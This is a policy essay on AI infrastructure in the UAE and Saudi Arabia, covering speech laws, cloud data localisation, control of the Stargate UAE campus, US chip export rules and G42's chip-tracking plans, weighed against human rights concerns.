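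The harm that critics infer from the general law is narrower but still plausible. Suppose a researcher at MBZUAI found that the face recognition in Dubai's police cameras often misidentified migrant workers. Publishing the result could contradict an official statement or damage the state's reputation, and either could lead to prosecution. A researcher aware of that risk would probably choose another subject. Self-censorship doesn't produce court cases, so the absence of prosecutions is weak evidence that researchers are free.

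Critics of holding AI conferences in the UAE object that some researchers cannot attend safely, either because the country criminalises same-sex relations or because they have criticised its government. EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language technology, met in Abu Dhabi in December 2022, and COLING, another large one, in January 2025. Neither meeting is known to have led to an arrest. But Amnesty International describes two activists whom the authorities detained at Dubai's airport in 2025, one of them an Indian who documented abuses against migrant workers. Al-Qaradawi's case shows that a post written abroad can be enough to get someone detained. The danger to most attendees is very small, but organisers who choose Abu Dhabi are in effect asking their most outspoken colleagues to stay at home or join by video.

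### Would a closed state hide an AI failure?

Some critics conclude from these laws that a government that punishes bad news will not hear about its own AI accidents in time. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue this in *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They compare authoritarian AI development with two Soviet disasters, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the destruction of the Aral Sea. They attribute both to secrecy, centrally set targets and a reluctance to report problems, and say AI safety researchers warn against the same conditions.

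The three authors quote Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, whose reasoning differs from theirs. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio argues that autocrats make unsafe decisions because nobody checks them. He says they act on one interpretation of the facts with too much confidence and care more about keeping power than about harm to others. He compares them to a machine-learning system that keeps only the most likely explanation of its data, and democratic decision-making to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs every plausible explanation by its probability.

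In an example with invented numbers, advisers think a new AI system has a 60% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10, and a 40% chance of being dangerous and doing damage of 100. A ruler who considers only the more likely outcome expects to gain 10 and approves the system. Someone who weighs both outcomes expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34 and rejects it. Real democracies are often less careful, and private companies, whose founders may face few checks, make many of the important decisions about AI. Bengio also worries about the concentration of power in a handful of companies.

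Both arguments are about authoritarian states in general, and the Carnegie paper focuses mainly on China. The arguments apply unevenly to the Gulf. If an OpenAI model misbehaved in Abu Dhabi, engineers and customers in other countries would probably notice the same fault. The Emirati state's own uses of AI are easier to hide. If the permit system wrongly cleared a shipment of contaminated food, a local journalist who reported it could face at least a year in prison for contradicting the authorities. Officials might still fix the fault quietly, but other governments and companies would not learn from it.

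Gulf laboratories can reply that they publish more than many American ones. Researchers anywhere can download Falcon, Jais and K2 Think and test them for faults, and no Emirati official can stop them from publishing the results. The laboratories also recruit scientists with international reputations, such as MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, who came from Carnegie Mellon University, and these scientists could leave if conditions became intolerable. Releasing the models openly is a good answer to the charge that they are secret, but it does not help anyone find out how a ministry or a police force uses them.

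Companies offer a different defence, that they obey local law everywhere. Albergotti points out that Facebook, Google and Apple have long removed content at governments' request, and OpenAI would be doing nothing new in the UAE. But some social media companies also have safeguards that AI companies have not yet matched. According to the Oversight Board, they block a post only in the country that bans it, publish figures on government requests and tell users why their post was removed. The Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to name the law behind each refusal. OpenAI's promises for consumer ChatGPT come close to the Board's proposal on refusals, but the government version may have no such protection.

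Albergotti expects censorship of chatbots to fail more often than censorship of social media. A model can answer the same question differently each time, which makes it hard to control, and users find wordings that get around its restrictions. People can also run small open models on their own phones, where no company or government can filter the answers, and dissidents could share versions tuned to criticise their rulers. He is probably right about determined users, but most people will use whatever chatbot their school or employer provides. In the UAE, anyone who distributed a model built to mock the ruling family would also risk prison under the same laws that apply to mocking the family online.

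## Saudi cloud regions and Stargate UAE: who controls data and compute

Rights groups were campaigning against data centres for ordinary cloud storage in Saudi Arabia four years before Stargate UAE was announced. In December 2020 Google agreed with Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, to open a cloud region in the kingdom, mainly for businesses there. Access Now and a Canadian legal clinic asked Google how it had checked the risks to human rights. Google replied that it had commissioned an independent assessment and acted on the results, but it did not describe the steps it had taken, according to Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia* (2021).

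In May 2021, Amnesty and 38 other groups and individuals asked Google to halt its planned Saudi cloud region until it could show publicly how it would reduce the human rights risks (Amnesty International UK). They also asked Google to say which kinds of government requests it would refuse (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Google opened the region in Dammam in November 2023.

Amazon faced the same objection in 2024, after announcing a Saudi cloud region for 2026. Access Now's *Bad for human rights and for business* called on the company to halt the launch. The group had asked Amazon how it would protect people's data from unlawful government access. It described Amazon's reply as "brief, inadequate, and dismissive" but did not quote it.

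At Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, a shareholder motion asking for a report on data centres in "countries of significant human rights concern" won 27.48% of the vote, according to *Report on Data Operations in Human Rights Hotspots at Microsoft Corporation* in PRI's investor database. PRI records 32.03% for the same request at another meeting. GeekWire reported that the 2025 motion named Saudi Arabia, and that a separate motion on whether Microsoft's human rights checks work won more than 26%. None of the six shareholder proposals at that meeting passed (The National, 2025).

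The second motion returned in 2026 with a better example. IPJC (2026), a faith-based group, pointed out that *The Guardian*, rather than Microsoft, had discovered that an Israeli military unit was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ended that contract. It could not access the information that the evidence came from, which is a problem for any promise of due diligence in the Gulf. A cloud company that cannot read its customers' files protects their privacy, but it also cannot tell when a police force is using its service to track dissidents.

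SMEX's *Mapping Tech Companies’ Cloud Expansion in the Gulf*, a policy brief based on a longer study, covers six US companies (Amazon, Equinix, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). SMEX found no public evidence that any of them had carried out a human rights assessment. It spent eight months mapping data centres from company announcements, government websites and news reports. This method can show where the companies are building and what they have failed to publish, but the brief cites no case of a Gulf government taking data from one of these sites.

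### How a government could get the data

SMEX's argument depends on data localisation, which means keeping data inside the country it comes from. In a hypothetical case, a Jordanian company runs a discussion app whose Saudi users post under pseudonyms, and it stores all its data in Frankfurt. A new Saudi rule then requires it to keep those users' data in the kingdom, so it rents space in a Riyadh cloud region.

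If Saudi security services want the name behind a pseudonym while the data are in Frankfurt, they need help from a German court, an insider or a hacker. Once the data move to Riyadh, they can send an order to the cloud company's local office, whose staff they can arrest. Data protection law does little to prevent this. The Saudi law lets organisations disclose personal data without consent when a public body needs them for security, and the Emirati law exempts government data and the security and judicial authorities. SMEX criticises both laws for vague wording and loopholes. If the cloud company hands over the data, nobody outside will hear of it unless the company publishes figures on such orders, as SMEX recommends.

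The app's owner could prevent this by encrypting the data and keeping the key abroad, because the cloud company would then have only scrambled files to hand over. But software, including AI models, usually has to unscramble data to work with them.

The new risk of government access created by a Saudi cloud region falls mainly on foreign companies and their users. The authorities could already order a Saudi clinic or bank to hand over its records, wherever it rented its servers, and Gmail accounts do not move to Dammam when Google sells storage to businesses there. SMEX accepts that governments commonly control data stored on their territory, but it objects in this case because of how these governments have treated their critics.

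Saudi Arabia has also obtained data without a local data centre. Human Rights Watch recounts how two people were accused of accessing dissidents' private information at Twitter, which let the Saudi authorities unmask anonymous critics. One of those critics, Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, received a 20-year sentence in April 2021. Storing data abroad therefore doesn't protect it from a disloyal employee. But US prosecutors could charge the Twitter employees, and a jury convicted one of them in 2022, whereas staff in Riyadh who complied with a Saudi order for data would be obeying Saudi law.

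### Who controls what at Stargate UAE

Compute raises a different problem, because whoever controls the chips decides which AI models run on them and for whom. Several parties share that control at Stargate UAE. The site's most valuable asset will be the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's involvement.

| Layer | Who controls it | What the UAE could do | What could stop it |
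|---|---|---|---|
| Land, power and buildings | G42 and Emirati utilities | Tax, inspect, cut the power, seize the site | Loss of tenants and investors |
| Chips | Probably G42, as owner | Keep them and give them to other users | Dependence on the US for new chips |
| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Regulate the operators, put pressure on local staff | Operators can lock the site from abroad |
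| Model weights | OpenAI | Demand a copy or try to extract one | Encryption, and OpenAI's control of updates |
| Stored data | The customers, under Emirati law | Order disclosure | Keys that customers hold abroad |

The last row offers the least protection when the customer is the Emirati state itself. That would be the case under Larry Ellison's plan for government agencies in SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the partners' joint launch statement. A week earlier, the U.S. Department of Commerce had announced that the campus's compute was for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The two statements are compatible, since a ministry could rent its share through Oracle.

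OpenAI has the most control over the model weights. In a security statement for its foreign partnerships, it promises that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval. It also says it will review the risks before each deployment, because some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain sites. OpenAI could therefore run an older model in Abu Dhabi and keep its best one in the United States.

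If Emirati troops occupied the building anyway, the operators could cut the connection and withdraw the keys that unlock the weights. The UAE would then have chips and encrypted files or, if the cutoff failed, a model that fell further behind with every release it missed. The chips could still run freely available models, though operators replace such equipment every three to six years, according to the Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. By seizing the building, the UAE would lose its American suppliers and probably its standing with its main military partner.

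Governments are more likely to gain influence through ordinary bargaining. The three Carnegie researchers point out that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into its territory. OpenAI is more exposed than most companies, and an official could seek a favour from it without making threats. The UAE president's brother chairs the company that builds its data centre, and Emirati agencies are its customers. Lee (2026) also reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

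A host could also threaten to switch the chips off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the power of oil exporters, and think a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could do real damage. They cite an estimate that AI data centres will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. On that estimate, the full Emirati campus would account for just under 5%, but its first 200 megawatts for only 0.2%.

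### How much AI to put in the Gulf

Most policy researchers who worry about this accept AI data centres in the Gulf but disagree with Washington about how many to build there and for which models.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend working with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily, and spreading data centres across democracies. The risks they list include the Gulf governments' ties to China and their wish to use AI for surveillance and social control. Their financial model suggests that this caution would cost little. It compares a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, and the UAE comes first, but only 3.5% ahead of the United States in lifetime value. The advantage comes mainly from speed, since a typical project takes about 22 months to start operating in the UAE and 24 in the United States. In a scenario with a long war, the UAE drops to sixth place.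 These figures are averages, however, and a company that cannot get enough electricity at home would gain more than 3.5% by building in Abu Dhabi.

In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Egan (2025) warns that without adequate safeguards, non-democratic countries with capital, energy and flexible regulations could surpass US computing capacity. She would keep the training of the most capable models in the United States and its closest allies, offer partners less powerful compute, and continue to build secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. This limit on training would be hard to enforce at Stargate UAE, because a cluster with the computing power of two million H100 chips can train large models as well as answer users' questions.

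Supporters of the American policy reply that refusing exports would favour China. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that clear standards for approved exports encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. Microsoft and Nvidia had made much the same argument against the Biden administration's stricter rules, according to The National (2026). In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times. President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, said the UAE also agreed to fund AI infrastructure in the United States at least as large as its own.

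The China argument looks weak for chips at present. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China produced 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and would produce 1–2% as many in 2026. China could hardly have filled a gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi without leaving its own companies short. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that the window for Gulf partnerships may be narrowing as Chinese chips improve. The argument looks stronger for cameras and police software, which China already sells in the region.

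OpenAI says its programme is "rooted in democratic values", and its security statement offers countries "democratic AI rails" as an alternative to AI that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power. This description fits the models, whose rules are set by an American company, better than the site, over which an unelected government will have power. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for "democratic AI"* describes the programme as a way to sell OpenAI's technology to countries and turn them into investors, which is probably closer to the contracts.

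In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI* that non-democratic countries with large data centres pose a much smaller danger than China, because they do not develop frontier models themselves. He still urged caution over very large sites, since a government could expropriate one and use the AI inside it for its own ends.

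Amodei had defended taking Gulf investment in a 2025 message to staff obtained by WIRED. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as accepting that money from the UAE and Qatar would "enrich dictators". He estimated that at least $100 billion in capital was available in the Middle East, and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without it. The two positions are compatible, because a passive investor cannot seize a data centre. But he also conceded that the prospect of further investment could give these governments some soft power over Anthropic, and OpenAI faces the same pressure in Abu Dhabi.

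G42 defends itself by citing reciprocity and technical controls. According to Inc. Arabia, it promises to match in the United States what it builds in the UAE, with "symmetry and trust at every layer".

### Export licences and chip monitoring

Freifeld reported in *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments* that since October 2023 American exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East. The 2025 agreement with the UAE loosened these controls, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that only data centres under approved American operators could run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The Emirati ambassador told Middle East AI News that the first shipment under the agreement arrived in May 2026 (*US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*).

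Two months later Washington dropped the licence requirement for the most important buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the new rule, which took effect on 10 July. Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, can now import advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, can do the same. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do so until 6 April 2027, by which date they must become American companies or apply again. A security agency that wants chips for surveillance can therefore import them itself and does not need to seize Stargate UAE.

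The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change by the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support in the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing "the diversion and misuse" of American technology. Diversion means goods reaching a forbidden user, such as a Chinese company. The bureau did not define misuse, and its rule contains no condition on surveillance or human rights. The rule also eases access to some items in the crime-control category, which covers certain police equipment that the United States restricts partly to keep it from abusive governments.

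The United States can still punish repression. The July rule leaves other limits on end uses and end users in force, including the Entity List, a trade blacklist to which the United States added NSO Group in 2021 over spyware attacks on journalists and activists. It could also add an Emirati police agency, but someone would first have to uncover the abuse, and the administration would have to be willing to offend an ally.

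To guard against diversion, G42 announced in February 2026 that it intended to continuously verify the location and physical control of its American chips and to track their use with cryptographic records, down to single tokens. The chips would operate inside a controlled environment with staff screening, access limits and logs. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that the controlled environment was running by April, but that G42 and its partners were still exploring the continuous monitoring.

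This would do little to restrict repression at home. In a hypothetical case, the interior ministry rents some of G42's chips to read phones that police have seized from activists. The ministry would pass every check, because the chips have not moved, it is an approved user, its staff have passed the screening, and no Chinese company has access. It would fail only if it lent the chips to a company like Huawei.

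If Washington asked for it, the same records could also help identify customers that use the chips against peaceful critics. A licence could require G42 to name its police and intelligence customers to an independent auditor, and to cut off any that did this. Token counts alone would not be enough to identify them, because about fifteen chips could process a whole country's daily messages, and that volume would hardly stand out.

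### Private companies and the US government

Defenders of the Gulf projects can object that Americans don't vote on who controls compute either. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In an essay that Magee quotes, Amodei himself calls AI companies the "next tier of risk" because they control large data centres, train frontier models and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

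The US government has also sought little public input on the Gulf. The Commerce Department issued its July rule without inviting comments, and the rule took effect four days before the Federal Register published it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US investigators can order an American company to hand over data wherever it is stored, so a file that such a company keeps in a Saudi cloud region could be subject to demands from both governments.

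The objection is right about the companies and weakens OpenAI's claims about democratic AI, but it does not make the two places equivalent. *The Guardian* could expose what Microsoft's Israeli customer was doing, and Microsoft's shareholders could propose a vote on it. A journalist in Abu Dhabi who published a similar story about an Emirati ministry could go to prison.
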